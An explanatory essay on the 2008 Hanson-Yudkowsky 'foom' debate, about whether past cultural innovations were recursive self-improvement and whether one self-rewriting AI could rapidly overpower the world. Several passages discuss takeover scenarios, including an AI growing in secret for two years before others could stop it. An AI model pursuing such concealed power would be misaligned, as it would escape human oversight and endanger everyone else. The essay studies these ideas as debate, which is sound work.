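# Were writing, science and other cultural innovations recursive self-improvement? The dispute in the foom debate

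## What was the foom debate about?

In the foom debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what would happen once an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky held that one such system could go from unremarkable to far more capable than everyone else on Earth within weeks, or even hours. He called this rise "foom". Hanson thought it very unlikely. He also expected machines to change the economy enormously, but with many firms and countries sharing in the change, as they had in the industrial revolution.

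Much of the argument was about whether history offers precedents for a self-improving AI. People acquired language, then farming, writing and science, and these made further discoveries come faster. If that was already a case of something improving its own ability to improve, forecasters could use it as a guide to AI. Yudkowsky thought the comparison misleading, because the human brains making these discoveries stayed much the same throughout.

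### Who argued, and where

In 2008 Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but he based his AI forecasts mostly on what economists know about growth. Yudkowsky, then in his late twenties, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had helped found, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His subject was "Friendly AI", meaning a powerful AI whose aims would be good for people.

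Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, and they argued there in posts and comments. Their first exchange came in June 2008, after Hanson had posted about innovation and what past growth implied for the future. Yudkowsky set out his own reading of history on 23 June, and Hanson answered the same day. They resumed the argument on 12 November, when Hanson posed a puzzle about an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and go on until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Three days later he asked why, if UberTool is not a reasonable bet, the same story is reasonable about a small team of AI minds. The posts ran until the middle of December, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

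Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person on 29 June 2011, at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience voted on whether the pioneers of an intelligence explosion would soon hold a much bigger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Yudkowsky argued that they would and Hanson that they would not. The vote was 45 for and 40 against before the debate, and 32 for and 33 against afterwards, when many more people were undecided. Hanson counted this as a win because he had lost fewer supporters, but added that it probably showed little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

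In 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. It contains the posts, a transcript of the Jane Street debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report in which Yudkowsky reworked his side of the case. Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post listed on LessWrong, the discussion site to which Yudkowsky had moved his own writing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a lot. In November 2008, Hanson listed among their shared views that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. At Jane Street he said he was glad that Yudkowsky was doing this work. They differed modestly over the likely route. Hanson expected engineers to first scan human brains and run copies of them on computers,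 while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. They disagreed much more about how likely it was that a single hand-written AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of that below 1%, and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

### Foom: a fast rise in one place

Yudkowsky's side of the debate drew on an older idea. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a still better machine, which could do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, presents Good's passage alongside similar ones by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the mathematician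 John von Neumann. When Hanson credited Yudkowsky with the idea of a sudden takeoff, Yudkowsky credited Good instead.

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by "foom" on 1 December 2008. He wrote that at some point in the development of AI there would probably be "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. By "foom" he meant that the AI would end up vastly smarter than anything else around, able to produce in a short time technology that would take people decades. He gave molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, as a probable example. He said that a machine with the mind of a little Einstein but no means of acting on the world would not qualify.

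This definition combines two claims, that the rise would be fast and that it would be local, and either could be true without the other. The rise could be fast without being local if thousands of companies built rapidly improving AIs and bought from and copied one another, so that the whole economy sped up and no single system pulled far ahead of the rest. It could be local without being fast if one laboratory slowly drew away from its rivals over a generation. Yudkowsky observed that most of his critics disputed the speed, whereas Hanson disputed the locality.

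Hanson also had doubts about the speed of foom. He thought the record of past growth gave reason to watch for a shift, sometime in the next century, to a world economy growing hundreds of times faster than today's. But he expected the shift to take several years and to involve the whole world. Yudkowsky was less committed to a one-week foom than his critics supposed. In his closing statement he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson replied that if such an AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the foom would still be local, and that people have kept secrets for two years before.

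At Jane Street, Hanson used three past upheavals as a benchmark for what "local" would have to mean. When humans first appeared, they displaced their nearest rivals almost completely, because the two could neither trade nor learn much from each other. Early farmers gained less from their head start. Hanson estimated that roughly half of farming's expansion came from farmers spreading into new land and half from their neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. Industry gave its first regions an advantage, but Edinburgh and northern Europe needed a large trading economy around them, and others could imitate what they did. The pioneers took a smaller share each time, a pattern that would be reversed if an AI in one basement outgrew the world.

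This mattered because if one system pulled far ahead of all others and needed little from them, how it treated them would depend only on its values. If many systems advanced together, each would still have to trade and keep agreements, and Hanson trusted property rights and ordinary institutions to do much to keep the peace.

Hanson tried to write out the argument for foom himself after failing to draw a full version from Yudkowsky. In his reconstruction, a machine intelligence can rewrite all of its own source code and redesign its hardware, while people understand their brains so poorly that they mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The machine can therefore improve more of itself than a person can, and its growth speeds up as it gets smarter. Because it grows faster, it eventually wins however far behind it starts, and with a large enough advantage it might win in days.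 Yudkowsky replied that his thesis was a little different. It rested on how much improvement a given amount of effort had produced over the history of life and of human thought, and on what happens when the thing making the effort is also the thing being improved.

### Recipes, memory and growth

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which the thing that gets better is also the thing doing the improving, so each gain helps to produce the next. Yampolskiy calls this getting "better at getting better" and distinguishes it from simply having more of something. A computer that buys extra memory of the kind it already has runs better but is no better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster type of memory might be.

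The example of a cook illustrates the difficulty. If she learns a recipe for soup, she can make a new dish, but she doesn't get better at learning. If she learns how to learn recipes, for example by finding that it helps to taste as she goes, change one ingredient at a time and keep notes, she will learn every later recipe more easily. Her learning has then improved her learning. If a drug or an operation improves her memory so that she remembers every dish after one tasting, all her later learning will also be faster, but because her brain has changed.

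The recipe and the note-taking are both content, which is what a mind knows, including what it knows about how to learn. The memory is part of its architecture, the mechanisms by which it perceives, learns and reasons, whatever it has learned so far. Language, writing and science look at first like content shared across a species. The dispute is whether knowledge about how to learn, passed on and refined for thousands of years, already counts as recursive self-improvement, or whether the term should be reserved for something that can change how its own memory works.

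Neither debater kept strictly to these senses. Hanson defined a system's content as its small, modular features and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones, a definition that would fit a city as well as a mind. He also counted as content much that a baby is born with, such as inherited expectations about which patterns deserve attention. Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture, but he counted some know-how as architecture, such as knowing to look for causes. As a result, one man could have classed as content some of what the other credited to architecture.

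Still, the distinction mattered, because Hanson thought that locality depended on it. In December 2008 he imagined a large community of AI developers with paying customers and common standards, whose systems improve mainly by accumulating more and better content. That industry might grow very quickly as a whole, but if everyone shares content, it is hard to see how one project would get far ahead of the others. He gave the Jane Street audience the example of someone who finds New York badly laid out and builds a better-planned city in the desert. He predicted that few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the huge number of people and particular activities already in it.

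A lone AI would have a better chance if progress came from architecture, in the form of a few deep insights that one team could find and keep. Hanson calculated that twenty such insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million. He judged that far too little, since an AI that starts out unimportant and ends up overpowering the world would need a gain of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky disputed that target. He imagined programmers spending some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would gain two to six orders of magnitude by its own efforts. That would be enough for it to build nanotechnology, and further gains would follow. On his figures, a million-fold gain is at the top of the range needed for the middle stage, so they disagreed partly about where to start counting. Hanson also said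 that he had seen no sign in AI research of twenty such insights close enough together that each leads to the next.

### Why the past matters

Hanson's other main term, "growth mode", comes from economic history and means a long period in which the human economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson identifies three past modes, foraging, farming and industry, with a rare and abrupt jump from each to the next. Each jump was like moving savings from an account that had paid the same interest for years to one that paid many times more.

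He proposed treating AI as a candidate for the next jump and asking what the earlier ones had in common. This makes sense if humanity has been improving its own ability to improve all along. In that case, the arrival of farming was the same general kind of event as the arrival of a self-improving AI would be, and the record of growth offers some evidence about how often such events happen and how widely the gains spread.

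Yudkowsky objected that a trend is only as reliable as the causes that produce it. In a post of 18 November 2008 he allowed that track records work well for familiar undertakings. For example, the time similar projects took is a better guide to when a project will finish than its plan. But he thought the method failed where the underlying causes change. Moore's Law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips, was produced by human engineers whose neurons all run at the same speed. If better-designed minds that think a million times faster replaced them, he saw no reason to expect the old rate to hold. He argued that the best anyone can do then is reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions, such as that progress ought to speed up, though he did not claim to know by how much.

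Applied to all of history, the objection is that language, writing and science changed what people knew and how they learned, while the brain doing the learning stayed roughly the same. History would then contain no example of a mind redesigning itself. "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not", he wrote, and extrapolating from the past would be little help in predicting what that loop will do.

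Hanson did not think the historical record settled the matter either. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the historical series would fail to continue roughly as before, and in 2013 he called the series a useful but weak starting point. He objected to what Yudkowsky offered in its place. Everything is new to us at some point, he said, and we make sense of it with concepts gathered from older things. Thousands of researchers had used the concepts of growth economics over decades, while Yudkowsky had developed his own, which hardly anyone else had yet tried. Hanson saw an AI's ability to alter its own design as one more factor in growth. Dozens of such factors had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times.

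## Why did some say that humanity was already improving itself?

Hanson began his case with tools, writing in his post about UberTool that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes the aid runs in a circle, so that A helps to improve B, B helps with C, C with D, and D with A. For example, a lathe can cut an accurate screw, and a toolmaker needs accurate screws to build a more precise lathe.

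Hanson thought such cycles contributed to growth all the time. If a cycle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the whole set may improve very fast for a while. He called this a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he thought at most three had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy. An investor in UberTool would be betting that the company had found another. Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to trying UberTool's approach, but Engelbart's team never displaced much.

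Yudkowsky accepted some of this. He answered that a convincing UberTool would have to do something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming set too low a standard. He saw no reason why a plan that really looked like a much larger innovation than farming should have a smaller impact than farming did.

Hanson had drawn up that list himself five months earlier, in *In Innovation, Meta is Max* (2008). Studies of particular innovations in biology, technology and business suggested to him that most of the value comes from enormous numbers of small improvements. Even the computer needed scores of supporting inventions before it was worth much. He found it hard to name inventions that had visibly changed the world's steady growth, with perhaps four exceptions: whatever allowed animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. In less time than the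 old economy took to double, each made further innovations accumulate at least sixty times faster. After a sixtyfold speedup, an economy that had doubled every thousand years would double about every seventeen.

He called these four "meta-innovations" because they changed how fast other innovations accumulated. He wrote that the first human minds, the first farmers and the first industrialists were not much better at hunting, gathering or building than their immediate ancestors, but "mainly just better at getting better faster". Yampolskiy later described recursive self-improvement in almost the same words.

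The list is weaker evidence that *humanity* improved itself than it first appears. Natural selection produced animal and human brains, so only farming and industry could be cases of self-improvement. An innovation can also speed up all the others without making anyone a better inventor, as farming may have done by feeding more people. Hanson also noted that his data covered only innovations that had improved the world overall, so they could not rule out very large "predatory" ones, which benefit one group at the expense of the rest. An AI that overpowered everyone else would be an innovation of this kind.

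### Hanson's question about the word "recursive"

On 16 November 2008, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead of the others. Yudkowsky suggested adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs or changes how it is built. He thought it helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list but was not sure he understood this one. He did not see that AIs had a greater cumulative advantage, in which earlier wins make later ones easier, than human teams with tools.

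His puzzlement is understandable. A team that makes tools for making tools uses its output as input, so by Yudkowsky's wording it should score fairly high.

Nine days later, Yudkowsky wrote that one way to see the trouble with a computer mouse was that it "isn't recursive enough". If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he said, there might have been cause for concern. Hanson replied in a comment that many important innovations can be thought of as changing the range of things that people can change. Each one let people usefully and deliberately develop some part of what they had inherited that they could not develop that way before. Each addition to the range also creates more ways to improve everything else in it. Hanson asked, "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" and why the name should be kept for changes to our mental architecture.

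Farming fits the description well. Foragers took wild grasses more or less as they found them, while farmers chose which seeds to sow and so changed the plants over many generations. The harvests freed some people from finding food, and some of them worked on better ploughs and better ways to store grain. Writing did something similar for arguments. Once an argument is on a page, its author and other people can reread it, find the weak step and repair it, which lets them work on their ways of reasoning too.

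On this account, designing a mind is the next in a series of innovations that goes back thousands of years, and it might turn out to be the most important so far. But Hanson wanted a reason to put it in a class of its own. He also observed that the growth rate had very rarely changed, even though each innovation could in principle raise it, and this made such a reason harder to find.

In the reply printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky addressed a different part of the comment, about how much computers help office workers. He addressed the question about the word six days later.

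### Mates, culture and computers

On 1 December, in the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky complained that he kept meeting people who denied there was anything new about an AI rewriting itself. They told him that humanity was already improving itself and was already in a foom or a "Singularity", a popular name for a period of runaway technological change. Tim Tyler, a programmer who often commented on these posts, replied that he was one of these people. He said he found no coherent counterargument in the post, and named several loops of improvement that he thought were already running.

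The oldest example was sexual selection. Tyler argued that our ancestors used their brains to choose mates, and that these choices had shaped the brains of later generations for millions of years. People had influenced the evolution of dogs in the same way, by deciding which ones bred.

Yudkowsky thought this argument so weak that he cited it as an example of the silliness he was complaining about. He asked readers to imagine Jane Cavewoman falling in love with Johnny Caveman because she foresees that his slightly mutated visual cortex, useless in itself, will make further useful mutations possible, which is not how anyone chooses a mate. He said that sexual selection puts more pressure on particular traits but leaves evolution as blind as before, and often makes it worse by favouring traits that are no use for anything else. Ben Jones, another commenter, recalled a species of bird in which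 females preferred large tails until the males could barely fly from predators. Jones allowed that there might be some kind of loop, but "K definitely < 1". Here k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off, and if it is below 1 the chain dies out.

Tyler later partly conceded the point. He wrote that the new thing about the future was intelligent design, not intelligence, because in the past "we only really had intelligent selection". A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while an engineer can work out which change to make and make it. This is close to the difference Yudkowsky had in mind.

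Culture makes a stronger case. Phil Goetz, another commenter, argued that a civilisation uses the ideas, values and resources it produces to rewrite itself. He thought this similar to an AI improving itself, except that each round took a long time, and about as long as the last. Goetz said that a tribesman told in advance about the coming explosion of culture would have supposed it was all about winning more land from other tribes, but people went on to want many things the tribesman could not have predicted. An AI might likewise discover pursuits other than intelligence that take up much of its effort, which would slow its rise. Yudkowsky's objection to extrapolating growth rates does not really apply to this argument, because Goetz was asking what a self-changing system spends its gains on and used no past growth figures.

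Tyler's other loop was the computer industry, the subject of his essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Tyler thought that Good's intelligence explosion needed only an intelligent system able to modify its own algorithm, and that people and machines together already formed one. No one could design a modern processor without computers. When Tyler began programming, he wrote machine code by hand and spent much of his time fitting it into 32 kilobytes of memory. By the time he wrote the essay, software managed memory for him, translated his instructions, tidied up his code and found many of his mistakes. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had once asked for proof that an intelligent self-improving system could exist. Tyler thought it reasonable to offer civilisation as that proof.

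He also answered the point that human brains had stayed the same. He called it a fallacy to argue that the explosion has not begun because people design the machines and individual people are not getting smarter. Networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, he wrote, and both the machines and the networks are improving. Another comment under Yudkowsky's post made the blunter complaint that considering only the neurons misses the part of the system where all the change is happening, and that a person with tools should count as a single entity. The AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Ted Chiang later made similar arguments about civilisation rather than the individual.

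Yudkowsky had left himself somewhat open to this argument by writing that people who used direct brain-computer interfaces to become smarter, and then designed better interfaces, would also be a case of Good's explosion. Tyler joked that we have had brain-computer interfaces for decades, and that they consist of "keyboards, mice, eyes, arms, hands and software". If a wire into the cortex would make a person part of a self-improving system, it is fair to ask why a screen and a keyboard do not. The obvious answer is that the wire might change how the brain itself works, and not just what information reaches it. But an interface that only passed information faster would not change how the brain works either.

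Tyler's best argument about the evidence also came from the computer industry. He answered Yudkowsky's point about Moore's Law and the fixed speed of human engineers by saying that computers had been doing part of the research for years. Faster chips made engineers more productive, and the engineers then designed faster chips. The past trend already included this loop, he argued, so the loop was no reason to expect the trend to break.

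He was right that the trend does not come from unaided brains, but it doesn't show what happens when no people are left in the loop. Suppose a new chip takes ten months to design, five for the computers' work and five for the people's. Computers a thousand times faster would cut the total to a little over five months, and further speed would hardly help because the people would still need their five. If machines took over that part as well, this limit would disappear. Tyler agreed in his comment that this would be one of the few dramatic developments remaining, since the loop could then run at close to full speed. In the essay he still expected no sudden jump. He thought machines would be writing most of the code long before people left the loop, and that people would review it less and less often as their confidence grew.

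### Fast compared with whom?

Yudkowsky agreed that people had done something extraordinary. In a comment of 26 November he wrote that "Humanity is in a FOOM relative to the rest of the biosphere", but that it does not seem absurdly fast to us because we are inside it. He thought the important question for us was whether a "brain in a box in a basement" could do to human society what human society has done to everything else. He found it a little silly to conclude that, because we are already growing quickly, the difference between our growth and a superintelligence's cannot matter much. He suggested keeping "foom" for things that go very fast relative to *you*.

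This concession is larger than it looks, and it does not obviously help the people he made it to. If humanity is already in a foom, Yudkowsky could cite it as a precedent for one kind of mind leaving all the others behind in a short time by their standards. People who say that we are already in a foom usually mean it to be reassuring, but it would not be reassuring from the point of view of a wolf or a chimpanzee.

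Tyler's own definitions show why the restriction was useful. In a spoken summary of his essay, he said that by "explosion" he meant exponential growth due to a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb. But growth can be exponential at any speed. The essay traces the explosion back to the first animal brains and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the Cambrian period, 550 million years ago. That is about 37 doublings. Such growth can be called an explosion, but the word then doesn't indicate whether the next doubling will come within a week or after the end of the human species. One exasperated commenter pointed out that cave dwellers had used tools to improve their tools, and asked whether the intelligence explosion began with them. Tyler said no, because it had begun long before, with animal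 brains.

In the post of 1 December, Yudkowsky also answered the objection that self-improvement was nothing new. He contrasted people inventing agriculture, which they used to support more full-time inventors, with an AI directly rewriting its own source code. Before arguing about whether the two are likely to turn out similar in practice, he wrote, "you need to accept that they are, in fact, two different things". He suspected that some people called farming recursive self-improvement because the phrase sounds flattering and they wanted it to apply to humanity too. That may be true of some of them, but it hardly fits Hanson, who had asked why the line should be drawn there and had not suggested that farming and a self-rewriting program were the same thing.

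Yudkowsky himself was not always consistent about what counted as recursive. He called Engelbart's project "insufficiently" recursive. On 27 November he wrote that he would not yet rate computers as "very deeply recursive", because they had improved our thinking less than the Scientific Revolution had, although some ways of using computers to improve computers came close to being repeatable. In these remarks he treated recursion as a matter of degree and placed the Scientific Revolution somewhere on the scale.

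Yudkowsky's answer to a commenter called Ian C. makes a strict division even harder to defend. Ian C. asked whether a person who altered the genes that control brain development would count as the same class of recursion, only with a longer cycle. Such a person would be deliberately changing the architecture of minds like their own. Yudkowsky said that the returns would come slowly, partly because we know so little about how genes affect brains, and partly because each round would have to wait eighteen years for the children to grow up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 might have an almost inconceivable effect on society, but it would not be an intelligence explosion or "the kind of feedback loop I'm talking about". So he thought the designer had to understand the architecture as well as alter it, and the rounds had to be quick.

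### Which comparison to use

Hanson's reply to the post of 1 December did not defend any definition, but argued that a thing can look completely new or like one more example of something familiar, depending on which features one emphasises. In earlier cases, he said, growth through one channel had opened up others. He thought the question was how similar those cases were to an AI whose growing intelligence lets it change its own architecture in more and better ways, which amounted to asking which abstraction was most relevant. Yudkowsky answered that a comparison too coarse to represent the new loop could not be used to predict its effects. He likened doing so to studying how birds fly and extrapolating to a bird outside the atmosphere.

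Much of the quarrel up to this point was about words. That part would disappear if everyone called any loop of improvement "recursive", whether it ran through farms, universities or chip factories, and described an AI's special ability as rewriting its own learning algorithms. Hanson would have the answer he wanted about the name, and Yudkowsky would have the distinction he wanted between the two things. They would still disagree about AI. Hanson would expect the new ability to behave roughly as earlier additions to the list had, with a small chance of changing the growth rate and a smaller one of doing so for a single project. Yudkowsky would expect something unlike anything in the historical record.

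However, the choice of words somewhat affected the argument. History seems full of precedents if every improvement is called recursive, but it has none if the term is reserved for minds that rewrite themselves, regardless of how fast either process turns out to run.

Goetz's comment came closest to a question that evidence could answer, because it concerned how long each round of improvement takes, which can be measured whichever process is called recursive self-improvement. He thought none of the proposed precedents was similar enough to settle whether foom would happen. The key difference was that human institutions do not go through a "continual halving of the time per generation". If every round of improvement takes 25 years, ten rounds take 250. If the first takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten take just under 50 years, and the last takes less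 than three weeks. Real systems have limits that would stop the halving at some point, and no one in 2008 knew whether an AI's rounds would shorten like this at all.

Goetz said that one could correct for it when comparing the cases, but that he had not seen anyone do so. He did not object to Yudkowsky calling foom probable, but said that calling it almost inevitable would require equations with specific numbers. Tyler suggested using the growth of the computer industry since the 1950s. The reply was that someone would first have to show how to apply those numbers to an AI.

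## Which part of thinking did language, writing and science change?

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a post written on 23 June, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he was reluctant to extend past growth trends to an AI that rewrites itself. He thought that every process of improvement in history had left one part of itself more or less unchanged, and that this part, which he called the protected level, did most of the improving. This reason for treating a self-rewriting AI as a separate case did not depend on how "recursive" was defined.

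### The protected level

The idea starts from what Yudkowsky called an optimization process, meaning anything that reliably finds rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. If someone jumbles the parts of a car at random, the result will almost certainly not roll. Working cars exist because engineers look for designs that work, and cats exist because natural selection favoured the variants that left more offspring. He treated human thought and natural selection as two such processes, and in each he separated whatever does the designing from the designs it produces.

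Natural selection is simple compared with its products. Genes mutate and recombine, and some animals leave more descendants than others, but the anatomy of a single cat is immensely complicated. Some products make others possible. Neurons, for example, may have made large moving animals possible by letting one side of a body signal to the other. But a cat's genes do not improve the way natural selection works.

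Yudkowsky thought the same was true of science. Each discovery helps with later ones, so discoveries come faster and faster, but the scientists making them have the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. He described the brain as an interpreter, which in programming is a program that carries out the instructions in other programs and stays the same while it does so. The brain keeps "running untouched in the background" while human knowledge grows. He also compared history to leaping from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the journey goes well, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". He therefore did not take the speeding up of history as evidence that people had been improving themselves.

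Yudkowsky relied on a few comparisons to judge how much the untouched part contributes. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, did not reason that way from then on, because he had no means of building the rule into his own head. Yudkowsky also suggested telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment and seeing how far they got. And he pointed out that no training in rationality can turn a person picked at random into Einstein, which he took to show that a few small genetic quirks outweigh all the self-help books of the twentieth century.

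The Einstein example suggests only that relativity needed an unusual brain. Someone born with the same brain among the first farmers would not have discovered it. Similarly, the chimpanzee example shows that the experimental method is useless without something like a human brain, but not how much the method adds to such a brain.

### A bridge on five levels

In November Yudkowsky replaced the simple split between designer and design with five levels, and he described them again on 1 December. His example was someone building a bridge:

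- The metacognitive level is the process that builds the mind. For a human engineer this is natural selection, which produced the rules by which her brain grows.
- The cognitive level consists of the mind's own algorithms. They let the engineer picture the bridge, remember similar ones and have ideas about it, and she uses them all day without knowing how they work.
- Metaknowledge is what she knows about how to find things out. Science, for instance, teaches her to come up with hypotheses and test them, perhaps by loading a model until it breaks.
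- Knowledge includes how gravity works and how much weight steel can support.
- The object level is the problem at hand, a particular bridge over a particular river.

Yudkowsky arranged these levels as a tree of causes with the metacognitive level at the root. A change nearer the root has larger effects because it affects everything below it. If the engineer learns the strength of a new steel, she can build better bridges. If she learns a better way of testing materials, she can learn more about steel, concrete and timber. If her memory improved, she would get better at learning both facts and methods. Metaknowledge and knowledge are both content, while the mind's algorithms are roughly its architecture. He called the boundaries between the levels "semi-arbitrary".

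Yudkowsky thought people persistently underrate the cognitive level because they cannot see it. People notice when they say the word "apple", but they can't watch their visual cortex work out what an apple looks like upside down, and they knew about apples long before they knew they had a visual cortex. This was one of his criticisms of Engelbart. A word processor makes it much easier to move text around, but it doesn't change how the writer thinks of a good argument. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky made up figures for a writer who seems 20% more productive with the software but is at most 2% better at the kind of thinking that leads to further improvements.

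Yudkowsky's other evidence came from AI research. Researchers had tried to give programs knowledge by typing in facts as networks of linked concepts. He thought the result was "only a tape recorder playing back human words", because the programs lacked the algorithms that make use of knowledge. Hanson thought instead that Cyc, the best-known project of this kind, might simply not know enough yet.

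### Placing the innovations

Language changed thinking at a deeper level than writing or science did. When Yudkowsky retold the history of farming for Hanson, he began with evolution giving humans language, an understanding of cause and effect, and long-range planning. He therefore credited natural selection with the capacity for language, which makes that capacity a change to the mind's own algorithms. He guessed that our ancestors got better at modelling one another and then themselves, that this helped them develop language, and that language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals.

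In his view, language let people pass on what they learned. A cat learns all its life, but its knowledge is lost when it dies. A beaver builds dams but could never work out how to build a beehive, whereas people can design almost anything. Thanks to language, and later writing, each generation can also start from what the last one knew. In a dialogue he wrote in November, two imaginary observers argue about the newly evolved humans, and one predicts that "it's the ideas that will accumulate optimization, not the brains".

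If natural selection gave people language, they did not improve themselves by acquiring it, which takes language partly out of the dispute. However, the capacity for language is different from a particular language. People built up the vocabularies, number words and ways of arguing that children now learn. These are content, and Yudkowsky had little to say about them.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when listing major innovations. He put the trick of sowing seeds at the object level and gave it "no direct significance to optimization". Early farmers ate worse than foragers and may have thought slightly worse as a result. But there were perhaps a hundred times as many of them, so more thinking went on in total, and he allowed that farming "may have hit back to the meta level in that sense". He later distinguished the resources that an optimizing process has from how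 efficiently it uses them. In those terms, farming added brains without improving them. He doubted that a hundred times as many people produced ideas a hundred times as fast, especially before writing and telephones.

He was more interested in what farming led to. Farmers stay in one place and repeat the same work, so they can trade regularly. Regular trade led to records of debts, which led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses, which supported cities and specialized professions. Yudkowsky suspected that going from a hundred farmers who occasionally ponder a subject to one person who spends a lifetime on it was a bigger step than going from one pondering forager to a hundred pondering farmers.

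In a slightly different version he had told in June, tax collectors took the surplus crops, which led to governments, cities and specialized professions, and people in the cities then invented writing. In both versions, a practical way of getting food ended up changing how people think together. He called a sequence like this a cascade, in which one thing leads to a different thing, and distinguished it from a cycle, in which the same step repeats.

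Hanson agreed that writing was part of the sequence, but found it "historically implausible" as the main cause of faster growth. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did not help farming much. He thought specialization was a more promising candidate, though still hard to see as the main cause. His objection doesn't count against where Yudkowsky placed writing, because Yudkowsky was trying to track how fast ideas improve and Hanson how fast the economy grows.

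Yudkowsky classed specialization, science and mathematics as metaknowledge, or "discoveries about how to discover". His descriptions of the levels do not mention writing, but in June he had grouped it with science among our "innovations in the art of thinking", which is roughly the same category. A list of debts only stores knowledge, but writing becomes metaknowledge when people learn to use it to check arguments or compare results.

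Yudkowsky did not think these changes were small. He wrote that science and specialization "changed the exponents of our progress", meaning they raised the rate at which progress compounds. In the Jane Street debate, according to Sotala's summary, he cited the scientific method as a master trick for learning faster. He was answering Hanson's view that minds improve mainly by accumulating content, and he argued that there may be tricks for accumulating it much faster. This is consistent with his claim that science did not change the brain. But the unchanged brain matters less to the argument the more powerful he takes science to be, because science would then show how far a mind can go by changing only its content.

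### How much he conceded

Yudkowsky accepted that some past changes had altered the process of improvement itself. About two years before the debate, he wrote that people do not recursively self-improve "in a strong sense", though to a limited extent they improve themselves and even their ability to improve. In the June post he wrote that small changes "like sex or science" occasionally "hit back to the meta level", after which everything went faster. Sex changed how evolution works by adding the mixing of two parents' genes to mutation, reproduction and selection. In November he described history as having "mostly been a case of nonrecursive optimization".

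Other cases were harder to classify. A cell's boundary keeps chemicals together, so they share the benefit of whatever they produce. This made specialization possible but left the cycle of mutation and selection much as it was. Yudkowsky said that whether cells affected the meta level was "a matter of taste", then added that anyone who counts sex should count cells too. DNA stores information more accurately, which affects how evolution works. It also separated storing a design from carrying it out, which made a huge range of new designs possible. Yudkowsky wrote that "our abstractions are already breaking down" and that perhaps anything that opens up so many possibilities should count.

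If that suggestion is right, Hanson gets most of what he asked for. He had said that important innovations enlarge the range of things people can usefully change, and farming and writing both did so. In his reply to this post, he said that meta-level innovations might well be bigger than others on average, but that how much new territory an innovation opens up also helps predict its effect. Yudkowsky had already agreed that an innovation can be huge without being meta, and that progress can accelerate while the protected level stays as it is.

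The remaining claim is that the loop of human improvement never included the mind's own algorithms, while a self-rewriting AI's loop would. In human history, object-level improvements such as farming led to metaknowledge such as specialization, which in turn led to better farming and better bridges.

Yudkowsky also considered an intermediate case, a series of drugs that each add five points to people's IQ. He thought these would affect the protected level only slightly. He could believe that they would shorten the economy's doubling time to something like seven years. Even though the drugs would change the brain, he saw nothing wrong with extrapolating from history in that case.

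### Did the brain stay the same?

The argument depends on the brain having stayed roughly the same while people invented farming, writing and science. Yudkowsky claimed this for about the last ten thousand years, a period that includes all three but not language, which is much older. Human genes did change in that time. He mentioned the economic historian Gregory Clark's theory that some populations evolved to be more patient and industrious between 1200 and 1800. He thought the idea was crazy, but said that even if it were true, evolution would only have adjusted a few settings, which is very different from evolving a new ability that depends on many parts working together.

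A commenter called Pearson raised a more basic objection, that brains change within a single lifetime. People keep adding cells to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and blind people who read Braille devote more of their brains to their fingers. If learning to read alters the brain, culture may have been changing people's brains for as long as it has existed.

Yudkowsky replied that by constant brains he meant "brains with constant adaptation-algorithms", that is, with constant rules for how experience changes the connections in the brain. He said he had never meant that the connections themselves stay the same. On this view, a Braille reader's brain follows the same rules as anyone else's, and differs because it has learned from different experience.

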